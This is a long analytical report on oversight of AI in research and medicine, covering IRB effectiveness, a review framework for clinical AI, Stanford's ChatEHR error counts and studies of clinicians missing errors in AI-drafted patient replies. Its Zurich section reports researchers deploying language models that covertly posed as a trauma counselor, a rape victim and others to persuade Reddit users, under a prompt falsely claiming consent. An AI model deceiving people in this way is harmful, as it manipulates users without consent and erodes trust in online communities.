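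Review boards are hard to evaluate partly because nobody has a good measure of how well they protect subjects. A count of injured subjects would make a board that reviews cancer trials look worse than one that reviews questionnaires. Good investigators and careful sponsors also prevent harm, so a low count might have little to do with the board. The count would also miss injuries that a board prevented by stopping a dangerous study. HHS considered a national database of adverse events when it revised the Common Rule, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would mean much.

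Reviews of the research literature reach a similar conclusion. GAO cites four of them, including a 2011 review of empirical studies by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, as evidence that no validated measure of protection exists. Another of the four, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015), gathered 198 studies of ethics review and reported no consensus on how to judge it. There was so little systematic research even on what a typical board looks like that Nesom, Petrof and Moore surveyed 55 IRB directors for *Operational Characteristics of Institutional Review Boards (IRBs) in the United States*.

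In 2009, GAO came closest to testing review boards directly. It invented a medical device and sent a study protocol for it to three independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions doing the research. One approved it. GAO also successfully registered a fictitious board with OHRP. Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the one that approved the device later closed. But independent boards reviewed 48% of the investigational drug research in FDA data in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. GAO suggested mock protocols, peer audits and surveys of research participants as ways to measure whether boards notice ethical problems. HHS agreed with GAO's recommendation to examine such methods.

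None of this shows that IRBs fail to protect people, and they may deter investigators from proposing many bad studies. But anyone who copies the IRB for AI oversight would be copying an institution whose main benefit is still unmeasured.

### A framework for AI studies

The MRCT Center, a clinical research policy group at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard, and WCG, a company that runs independent IRBs, have developed new questions to help boards review research involving AI. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) begins, like HHS's guidance, with whether a project is human subjects research. Reviewers then establish what the AI is for, what is known about it and whether anyone has analyzed its risks. Only then do they consider an exemption. A reviewer who considered exemptions first could exempt a study because of its category even if the AI posed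 more than minimal risk. Under the framework, that study would go to the full board.

The later questions follow the same three stages of development as the University of Washington's guidance:

| Stage | What the researchers are doing | What the board should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Building a model from data | Where the data came from, whether consent covers this use, and whether combining datasets could identify people |
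| Translation | Testing and validating the model | What the model is for, how often it errs and for whom, and whether FDA device rules may apply |
| Deployment | Using the model in a study where it may affect care | Who checks its output before it affects a patient, and how the team will detect and handle changes in performance |

The framework suggests that boards consider at every stage whether data are "linkable" to a person, which is a broader test than whether the investigator can readily identify someone. During deployment, reviewers also ask whether the model is locked or can change, and which changes should require the study to return to the IRB. Settling this in advance would have been useful in Boston, where the team changed AMIE's underlying model halfway through the trial.

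Some of the questions go beyond the legal minimum. Even if a study qualifies for a waiver of consent, the board should ask whether its use of AI is a reason to seek consent anyway. Participants should know that researchers cannot remove their data from a model already trained on it. Reviewers should also look for safeguards against clinicians deferring to the AI or losing their own skills.

Under the framework, a hospital's routine use of a summarizer does not go before an IRB, since the opening question generally screens out work that isn't research. One later question mentions "potential downstream harms", but boards using the framework need not weigh the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes. The framework offers no evidence yet that boards using it catch more problems. Giving boards mock protocols with deliberate flaws, such as an unreported model update, would be a fairly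 inexpensive way to test this.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A study outside medicine gave research review a harder test. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post opinions for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive AI is when people don't know they are in a study.

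The researchers had asked for ethical review in April 2024, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Their application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization, one of which used chatbots in online forums. The ethics committee of the arts and social sciences faculty called that study "exceptionally challenging". The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). This advice was not binding, and The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) reports that the committee had no power to reject a study.

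The researchers did not tell the users or the moderators about the experiment, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They later apologized for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. For some posts, one model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and other models used the guesses to write a reply. The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, to screen out harmful ones. Even so, according to the moderators in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

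*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that personalized AI replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic AI replies 17%, against 3% for human comments. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, after discarding posts that were later deleted. The software developer Simon Willison raises a more basic problem in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The models were allowed to invent personas, so he suggests that the experiment may show only that debaters who make up life stories do better than those who tell the truth. The weakness of the evidence also matters ethically, because the researchers' main defense of the experiment was the value of its findings.

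The researchers also wrote that the university's ethics committee had "approved" the study, but the committee had only given nonbinding advice, which they had largely not followed. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or*, the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers never sought approval for the move to personalized replies.

The researchers deceived everyone whose post they answered, including the people who wrote the 583 posts they discarded. People disagree about whether they caused further harm. The university told the moderators that risks such as trauma were minimal. Users called the experiment "violating" and "very disturbing", and Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said their reaction was evidence of harm. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab worried about the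 forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. After the study ended, the researchers told the moderators and offered to debrief the users, but the two sides argued for more than a month before the moderators told the forum themselves. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish. One of the researchers reported receiving dozens of death threats.

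In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have required permission from the moderators and a debrief that let people withdraw their data. She thought an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted she might not have foreseen this. A committee that asked for the models' instructions would have had a better chance of foreseeing it, because those instructions allowed the models to invent personas.

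If the Common Rule had applied, an IRB could have stopped the study. The exemption for benign interventions would not have covered it, because nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers would have needed a waiver of consent, which requires the IRB to find that the study poses minimal risk. But the IRB would have had to disregard the danger that the researchers themselves emphasized, which was that others could use the same methods to manipulate opinion or interfere in elections. Damage to the forum would also have been hard to take into account, since the criteria concern risks to subjects, not to their communities.

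The Zurich committee promised to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. Its guidance from that September, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), doesn't mention such communities, although the committee may deal with them elsewhere. The guidance does require researchers who deceive participants to tell them immediately after collecting the data. But when an application covers a group of studies, as the guidance recommends for large projects, the researchers themselves judge whether a change of plan needs a new application. They need one only if the change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes".

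## ChatEHR at Stanford, a tool approved by hospital executives

Executives at Stanford Health Care in California decided that ChatEHR was ready for everyday use. The system lets clinicians ask a language model about a patient's electronic health record (EHR). *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford built, tested and launched ChatEHR. The paper doesn't mention an IRB, and routine use doesn't usually require IRB review.

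### How a patient's record reaches the model

In January 2024, Stanford gave its staff SecureGPT, a website where they could use commercial language models with patient information. Staff had to copy text from the patient's record and paste it into the site, which was tedious for one note and impractical for several years of notes. ChatEHR removes the need to copy and paste.

A language model can answer questions about a patient only if the relevant parts of the record are in its context window, the text it processes before answering. A clinician who opens ChatEHR inside the record system chooses which kinds of data to include and how far back to go. The software fetches the data, converts them into text and sends them to a model with the clinician's question. Early versions drew on a database that the hospital updated once a night, according to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure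 Medical AI Platform* (2025). Clinicians needed current data, so the team switched to FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records.

Some records are too long for a model's context window. The largest are about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The software splits these records into parts, has models process the parts at the same time, and combines the results. Most answers take less than 20 seconds, though those about very long records can take 50.

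The model also gets standing instructions to use only facts from the record and to point out when the record doesn't contain an answer. The team chose these instructions from three drafts by trying each draft on five questions about each of ten patients, and a physician scored the 150 answers. Stanford (2025) announced ChatEHR as a tool for gathering information, not for giving medical advice. The test questions still covered diagnostic reasoning and treatment planning, presumably because the team expected clinicians to ask about them.

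### Testing a fixed task and testing a chat window

Stanford uses ChatEHR in two ways. Automations send a model the same instructions for each patient, for example to find inpatients who could move to a unit for less sick patients. Users can also ask any question in a chat window.

To test an automation, the team collects records and has clinicians decide the correct answer for each one. Suppose they label 200 records and find 40 patients who could move. If the automation picks 45 patients, including 36 of those 40, it has missed 10% of the eligible patients, and 20% of its picks are wrong. Staff can repeat the test whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model.

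The team could not build a set like this for the chat window because nobody knew in advance what clinicians would ask. Stanford used software to sort the questions from the first twelve weeks after launch and found 849 kinds of task. MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models that Stanford researchers helped develop, covers 121 tasks. Only ten of the 20 most common uses of ChatEHR matched one of them. The sorting was approximate, since clinicians who checked 100 questions agreed with the software's labels only about 70% of the time. *Lessons from deploying the ChatEHR system at Stanford Medicine*, a short article in Nature Medicine, also concludes that benchmarks are not enough to monitor a tool like this.

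So the team looked at what people had already asked and measured errors in summaries, which are among the most common requests. This approach is sensible, but some clinicians have to rely on the chat window, or at least try it, before anyone can say how well it works.

### Stanford's review process

Stanford set up its process for reviewing AI, the Responsible AI Lifecycle, in 2023. It includes risk tiering and an assessment called FURM (Fair, Useful, Reliable Models). Christopher Sharp, Stanford Health Care's chief medical information officer, described FURM in a talk covered by Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Reviewers ask whether a tool fits the problem it is supposed to solve and what value it will bring, ideally before work on it begins.

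Some tools also get an ethics assessment, which collects people's views on a tool's benefits, risks and burdens, its fairness to different groups, and whether to notify patients. Shah and colleagues give examples of problems that such an assessment can raise and a benchmark would miss. Clinicians may fall into automation bias, or patients may expect a person to have verified the AI's output.

Shah and colleagues do not report ChatEHR's risk tier or the results of its FURM assessment. The chat window would have been hard to place in any tier, because a clinician might use it for a low-risk task, such as finding out who inserted a catheter, or for summarizing a complicated history just before deciding on surgery.

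The last steps are pilots, a decision by executives, and monitoring after launch. According to Sharp, Stanford's top executives sit on the governance committees instead of leaving the work to deputies. This probably makes them better informed, and a tool they support is less likely to run out of money halfway through.

Staff monitor system integrity (response times and failures), performance (the accuracy of the output) and impact (what people do with the output and what it costs). One automation looks for patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care. Clinicians who gave feedback agreed with 81% of its suggestions, and 20% of the patients they confirmed were then referred to hospice. Another automation looks for surgical patients who also need an internal medicine doctor. Clinicians agreed with 78% of its suggestions, and the internal medicine service saw half of the patients they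 confirmed.

These agreement rates cover only the patients whom the automations flagged. If the hospice automation misses a dying patient, clinicians get no suggestion to assess, so the agreement rate doesn't count the error. Stanford can estimate how often this happens only from its labeled records, and only if those include enough patients who should have been flagged.

### From 15 users to 7,000

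Stanford's first pilots, between February and October 2024, tested two automations. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, a model summarized a year of notes on each of 29 patients before they saw one of three physicians. About two-thirds of these summaries were usable. The other automation drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from medications, measurements and other data charted during the shift. Six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and harm, and only one-eighth were usable.

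The nursing drafts worked less well than the clinic summaries, though a hospital that had tried only the clinic version might easily have assumed otherwise. Part of the difference may be that the clinic summaries came from written notes, while the nursing drafts depended on picking out what mattered from a shift's worth of charted data. Stanford concluded that the nursing drafts needed much more work on the prompts and the data behind them. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* lists seven automations in routine use, and neither kind of summary is among them.

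The chat window had its own pilot, which began with 15 users in January 2025 and grew to 150 by June. Users filled in surveys, and the team interviewed 15 clinicians and administrative staff. It added features they asked for, including records from other hospitals. The team then checked 447 summaries from July and found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims in each. Many of the errors were events in the wrong order, mixed-up numbers or actions attributed to the wrong person. Others were misreadings of the plan of care, such as taking tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem.

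The team presented the pilot's findings to executives in August 2025 and got permission to launch. On September 9, Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each user first had to watch a training video that stressed verifying the model's answers before using them for decisions. Of 114 people who responded to a survey about the video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool. Their responses don't show whether they then verified the answers, and clinicians often miss errors in drafts they are supposed to check.

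Shah and colleagues do not report what error rate would have led the executives to refuse, and nobody may have set one. Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs for patient records*, asked Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, about ChatEHR's error rates. Shah did not know whether to call them high or low, and added, "Nobody knows." Few hospitals have measured such errors in real use or compared them with the errors clinicians make in their own summaries.

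The executives could have dealt with this uncertainty by expanding access in stages. Instead, they expanded it from 150 users to 7,000 eligible users in a single step, although use grew more slowly. By early December, 1,075 people had completed the training and about 100 used the chat window on a given day.

### How Stanford counts unsupported claims

No clinician could check thousands of summaries against full records, so Stanford adapted VeriFact, a tool developed by its researchers, to do it. The software cuts both the summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieves up to 200 passages from the record that are closest in meaning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether these support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage. Another prompt sorts the unsupported facts into hallucinations, which have no basis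 in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradict it.

Stanford ran the check on the July summaries and again on a 10% sample of conversations from September 9 to December 1:

| | Pilot | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

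The small improvement came almost entirely from fewer inaccuracies. Shah and colleagues give no margins of error, and the later users were a much larger group who may have asked for different things, so it isn't clear that the tool itself got better.

The number of unsupported claims also varied widely around the average. If half of the summaries after launch had at most one, the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. The paper does not report how many claims a typical summary contains, which matters because two unsupported claims out of ten would be alarming, while two out of a hundred might compare well with a tired resident's work.

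Between launch and December 1, ChatEHR produced 23,633 responses, of which about 30% were summaries. If the sample is representative, the number of unsupported claims in those summaries was roughly

$$23{,}633 \times 0.30 \times 2.33 \approx 16{,}500$$

or about 200 a day. About 5,200 of them would have been hallucinations. The estimate leaves out any errors in the other 70% of responses, which Stanford did not check in this way.

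The checker can be wrong in both directions. It counts a true statement as unsupported if the supporting passage isn't among the 200 retrieved, and it does the same with a reasonable inference that requires medical knowledge from outside the record. But if a doctor once entered the wrong diagnosis and colleagues copied it forward, a summary that repeats it passes the check. The team reviewed errors by hand to identify the kinds, but the paper reports no rate of agreement between clinicians and this version of the checker. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* offers some encouraging evidence from a related method. It found that a "jury" of several language models could reliably reproduce experts' judgments when checking the facts in clinical summaries.

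A larger gap is that the count doesn't measure harm. A note credited to the wrong author counts the same as a wrong lab value that could change a patient's treatment. In a second prompt, Stanford asks Gemini to rate the worst harm an unedited summary could cause, from 1 for none to 5 for death, but the paper does not report the ratings. Even those would only describe what might happen if someone relied on the summary. A hospital needs other evidence, such as staff incident reports, to find out whether patients were hurt.

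Omissions don't count either, so a summary that left out a patient's only drug allergy could get a perfect score. Another Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, drafted discharge summaries for 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit (Stanford, *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, 2026). In feedback on 100 drafts, physicians reported omissions in 25, more than inaccuracies (20) or hallucinations (two). They rated 88 of the drafts as having no potential for harm.

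Physicians thought one draft was likely to cause moderate harm. It included a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk. Everything in the draft may have been true, in which case ChatEHR's checker would have found nothing wrong with it.

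The physicians' figure for hallucinations is also far below ChatEHR's average of 0.73 per summary. MedAgentBrief may produce fewer because it does one fixed task with a fixed template. Physicians may also be overlooking some hallucinations, or the automated checker may be flagging too many. Having physicians and the checker assess the same summaries would help settle this.

### What users reported

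Users can give each ChatEHR response a thumbs up or down and explain what was wrong. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, the most common medical task, 73% of the feedback was positive.

A thumbs up from someone who hasn't checked the record is weak evidence that a summary is accurate. About half of the summaries had two or more unsupported claims, so many users who approved of a summary had probably received at least one such claim. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and thought them trivial.

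Users may also give less feedback as a tool becomes familiar. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a similar system at a university hospital in Brussels. After a pilot with 28 physicians, 1,028 people used the system over five months. Feedback fell after the pilot, even though more than half of the clinicians used the tool at least weekly. Stanford's automated count, despite its faults, is valuable because it doesn't depend on busy people volunteering complaints.

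### The savings estimate

Shah and colleagues estimate that the chat window saves about $2.2 million a year. They start from 100 daily users with three questions each, assume that every question saves ten minutes of searching the record, and value a physician's time at $120 an hour:

$$100 \times 3 \times \frac{10}{60} \times \$120 \times 365 \approx \$2.2\ \text{million}$$

The total requires this level of use on all 365 days of the year. With 250 working days it falls to $1.5 million.

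The estimate of ten minutes saved per question matters more, and the paper has no measurement to support it. The best evidence comes from MedAgentBrief, whose users thought they saved more than ten minutes on each discharge summary. Logs from the record system showed that they saved three at most, so clinicians can badly overestimate the time they save. Three minutes isn't necessarily right for ChatEHR, because writing a discharge summary is a different task from looking something up. At three minutes a question and 250 days a year, the chat window would save $450,000.

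VentureBeat reported a claim by Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information and digital officer, that emergency physicians in early pilots spent 40% less time reviewing charts during handoffs. A 40% reduction would save ten minutes if a review normally took 25, but only two if it took five.

The estimate also leaves out the time physicians spend checking summaries. Opening the original notes to verify a summary uses up some of the time it saved, so if Stanford judged the tool only by minutes saved, the tool would look better as clinicians became less careful. Shah and colleagues recognize this danger and suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents.

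Links from each fact to its source would make checking quicker, and Stanford planned to add them to ChatEHR. Penn Medicine's similar tool, Chart Hero, has them. So does a separate summary tool that a Stanford interviewee describes in Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*.

Stanford pays about $20,000 a year for the chat window's use of language models. The paper mentions staff time as a further cost but gives no figure. According to Trang, three full-time employees built and now maintain ChatEHR. At $450,000 a year, their pay could offset much of the benefit.

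The paper puts first-year savings from the whole system, including the chat window and automations, at $6 million. Trang describes this as mostly extra revenue from freeing beds sooner. One automation screens patients for transfer to a lower-acuity unit at Sequoia Hospital, and the transfers open beds at the main hospital for sicker patients. Stanford credits this automation with at least $2.4 million a year in added revenue from 1,700 transfers, and only about $100,000 in saved labor. Patients waiting for a bed may also benefit, but the added revenue is an expense for insurers. It's unclear how many of these transfers would have happened anyway, through case managers reviewing charts by hand.

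Stanford had no performance figure for this automation, because it went into use before the team consistently collected clinicians' feedback. Staff still review the shortlist, and their review should catch most patients who are too sick to move. But it would be useful to know how often they find such patients on it.

### Building, approving and judging the same tool

Stanford had practical reasons to build ChatEHR itself. Shah told Trang that the health system already runs about 1,500 IT systems, and that every new product brings its own integration problems, bugs and updates. Epic, which supplies Stanford's record system, sold separate tools for separate roles, so a pathologist couldn't use the summary designed for outpatient visits. Stanford also wanted to choose among models from several companies and to automate tasks that few vendors would bother with, such as reviewing agreements with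 insurers over the care of out-of-network patients.

Building ChatEHR in-house also let Stanford examine its errors. The team had the questions, answers and full records, and was free to publish its findings. A hospital that buys a summarizer may not get this access or freedom from the vendor.

Other hospitals may struggle to do the same. ChatEHR's three full-time employees worked within an IT department of 900 people, with help from clinicians, postdocs and students. Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at the California health system Sutter Health, told Trang that building such a tool takes significant engineering and constant maintenance. She expected health record vendors to offer the same features soon.

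Building in-house also removes the useful conflict between a vendor, which wants to sell its software, and a hospital, which has a reason to look for faults. The team that built ChatEHR also measured its errors, using a checker from Stanford. Data scientists at Stanford's medical school had created the FURM assessment. The hospital's finance team designed the method for estimating the tool's value, and executives of the organization that stood to gain the revenue approved the launch.

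Shah and colleagues published the failure of the nursing summaries and an error rate that a vendor might well have withheld, and there is no sign that anyone hid bad news. But they also present Stanford as a "national exemplar", and the paper doesn't describe anyone without a stake in ChatEHR deciding whether 2.49 unsupported claims per summary was acceptable. Stanford could have asked clinicians from another hospital to rate a few hundred summaries for harm, and its executives could have agreed beforehand what result would delay the launch.

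Some of the evaluation tools for ChatEHR were also still in development six weeks after it opened to 7,000 clinicians, Stanford HAI said in October 2025.

### Later results and the return of vendors

By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and had handled over 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab. Automations accounted for 60% of the system's use. An automation that screens for surgical infections had reduced chart review by 40%, and another had helped a contact center cut its backlog of referrals from five days to two. The hospice automation screened 600 charts a day to find between 10 and 40 eligible patients, which Stanford says saves 18 to 20 hours of work a day.

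The lab's page gives no newer count of unsupported claims. At the 2025 rate, 150,000 sessions would have produced more than 100,000 such claims in summaries alone. Newer models may well have lowered the rate, but outsiders can't know unless Stanford repeats the count and publishes it.

Vendors have begun to offer tools like the one Stanford had to build. In January 2026, Epic said it would add a chat feature within months. *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a connection in September that lets clinicians query patient records from ChatGPT for Healthcare. Shah has said that Stanford won't build its own version of anything Epic does well enough at no extra cost.

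Stanford has already made this choice once, when it switched off MedAgentBrief in April 2026 because its record vendor was about to release a similar tool. MedAgentBrief had been in use for about eight months. François Grolleau, one of its developers, said the researchers planned to create a system for evaluating vendors' AI tools. To repeat the ChatEHR count on a vendor's tool, they would need bulk access to its summaries and the records behind them.

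## Replies to patients drafted by a model and checked by a clinician

Stanford tells clinicians to verify ChatEHR's output, and hospitals give the same instruction to staff who use a language model to draft replies to patients. If the clinician misses an error in a draft reply, it goes to the patient.

Nearly 90% of US health systems have a patient portal, where patients can read their test results and write to their care team. Messaging rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. Clinicians often answer these messages after hours, and the extra work contributes to burnout.

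The usual drafting tool is part of Epic's record system. When a message arrives in the clinician's inbox, which Epic calls the In Basket, a language model drafts a reply using the message, selected information from the patient's record, and the vendor's prepared instructions. The draft appears with the message. The clinician can edit it or write a reply from scratch, and is responsible for whatever goes out. More than 100 health systems had tools of this kind by 2025.

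### Why hospitals made the check a condition

Early tests showed that the drafts were useful but not safe to send automatically. In 2024, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Physicians found 58% of the drafts acceptable as written and about 7% unsafe if sent unedited. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 7% is a poor guide to current drafts, but it helps explain why hospitals insisted on a "doctor in the loop". One of the researchers, Danielle Bitterman, warned that clinicians who relied on the drafts could miss harmful errors.

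The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Since January 2025, California has required clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to disclose this and explain how to reach a person. The law, reproduced by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), exempts messages that a licensed clinician has "read and reviewed", whether or not the clinician caught any errors.

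The clinician's check mattered more because many trials of these tools probably had no IRB review. Hu and colleagues list five trials run in live patient records as quality improvement studies, including one that randomized physicians.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well the check works. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and asked them to review and edit drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts:

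- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts they reviewed. Each error got past at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited.

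If at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed an error and at most 45% left the draft unedited, then at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. Anyone who monitors editing therefore can't assume that an edited reply was checked for errors.

Checking the drafts for the two clinical emergencies took more than proofreading. The ketoacidosis draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and all of it may have been accurate for that illness. To see what was wrong, a physician had to work out what the child's symptoms meant independently of the draft, and only five did. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, makes a similar point about omissions, which reviewers can find only by recognizing what is missing.

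Biro and colleagues suspected automation bias, along with fatigue and a tendency to stop looking once an answer seemed plausible. They also noted that most of the drafts were fine, which may have made the physicians less alert. The AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, warns of this effect, which it calls "vigilance decrement." In a more controlled experiment on automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

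Biro and colleagues' result is a rough estimate. 13 of 20 physicians missed one of the errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 85% for the true miss rate. No physicians answered the messages without drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the blood clot unaided. The patients were fictitious, and a physician who knows a real child has diabetes might react differently to a message about vomiting. But errors were probably much more common in the simulation, at four in 18, than in daily use. If vigilance falls as errors become rarer, the miss rate in a real clinic could be higher.

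There is also evidence that human review can work well. *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those notes had a definite right answer, what the clinician had said, but a reply to a patient has no original to compare it with.

### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

The physicians in the simulation had to deal with every draft, but clinic staff can ignore drafts and usually do. A team led by Soumik Mandal studied the computer logs of 75 staff at a large New York health system, covering more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. When the system showed a draft, staff clicked "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved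 the instructions to the model.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 seconds for other replies. If one reply in five starts from a draft, the average saving is about five seconds a reply, before counting the time staff spend reading drafts they don't use. The tool wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply.

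Low use of the drafts probably protects patients to some extent. In an earlier trial by Afshar and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarize, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts and sent only 2.6% with few or no changes. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians changed little or nothing in about 15% of the drafts they used. That is well below the 35% to 45% in the simulation, and is the best reason to think the simulation exaggerates the problem.

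The logs don't show whether clinicians reject the right drafts, but data from Stanford suggest that they only partly succeed. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts. The model found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians had used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they had discarded. Clinicians were much better at avoiding drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an unanswered question, than drafts that failed to direct a patient to more urgent care. Those failures were slightly more common in the drafts they used, by 1.1 percentage points.

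That pattern fits the simulation, but the evidence for it is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so one or two messages could account for the difference. Clinicians may also have corrected some of these errors before replying.

A study at Dartmouth helps explain why drafts miss emergencies. The researchers generated the drafts themselves, with models that the hospital system did not use for live messages, although Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies. The researchers started with 146,000 past conversations, used about 144,000 to train models, and tested the models on sets of 100 to 300 messages. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Software compared each draft with a clinician's reply, sentence by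 sentence, and measured how much of the reply the draft already contained and how much of the draft the clinician would have kept.

For the best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with added guidance, these shares were 43% and 20%. The researchers combined the two shares into a single score and concluded that the best models would reduce editing by about a quarter. A reply from another clinician, used as a draft, would have reduced editing by about the same amount (24%), so much of what looks like error in this test is ordinary disagreement among clinicians about what to write.

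The difference in questions is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies and 2% of drafts from three small models without special training. Medical assessments appeared in 34% of clinicians' replies and 89% of the models' drafts. In one example from the press release, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

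Newer systems write drafts that clinicians like much more. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six Mayo Clinic clinicians rated replies to 51 messages that required clinical judgment, without being told which system had written each reply. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, and the clinicians thought about 28% needed no editing. Two hospital-managed systems, which could retrieve more of the patient's record, scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought about 70% of their drafts needed no editing. The study did not establish whether the drafts were safe. If a hospital switched to such a system, clinicians would probably use more drafts and change fewer of them, so the accuracy of replies would depend more on the model.

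### How error rates and miss rates multiply

The number of harmful replies that reach patients depends on how many drafts clinicians use ($N$), the share of those drafts that contain a dangerous error ($e$), and the share of those errors that clinicians miss ($m$):

$$\text{flawed replies sent} = N \times e \times m$$

The following figures are invented for illustration, except the two-thirds miss rate, which comes from the simulation. In this example, a hospital's clinicians start 10,000 replies a month from drafts.

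| Illustrative case | Drafts with a dangerous error | Errors missed | Flawed replies a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 67% | 133 |
| Better model, same attention | 1% | 67% | 67 |
| Better model, less attention | 1% | 90% | 90 |
| Original model, careful checking | 2% | 20% | 40 |

In this example, a better model still helps even if clinicians check its drafts less carefully, but the benefit is smaller. The calculation also assumes that all errors are equally easy to miss, though the most dangerous ones may be the hardest to see.

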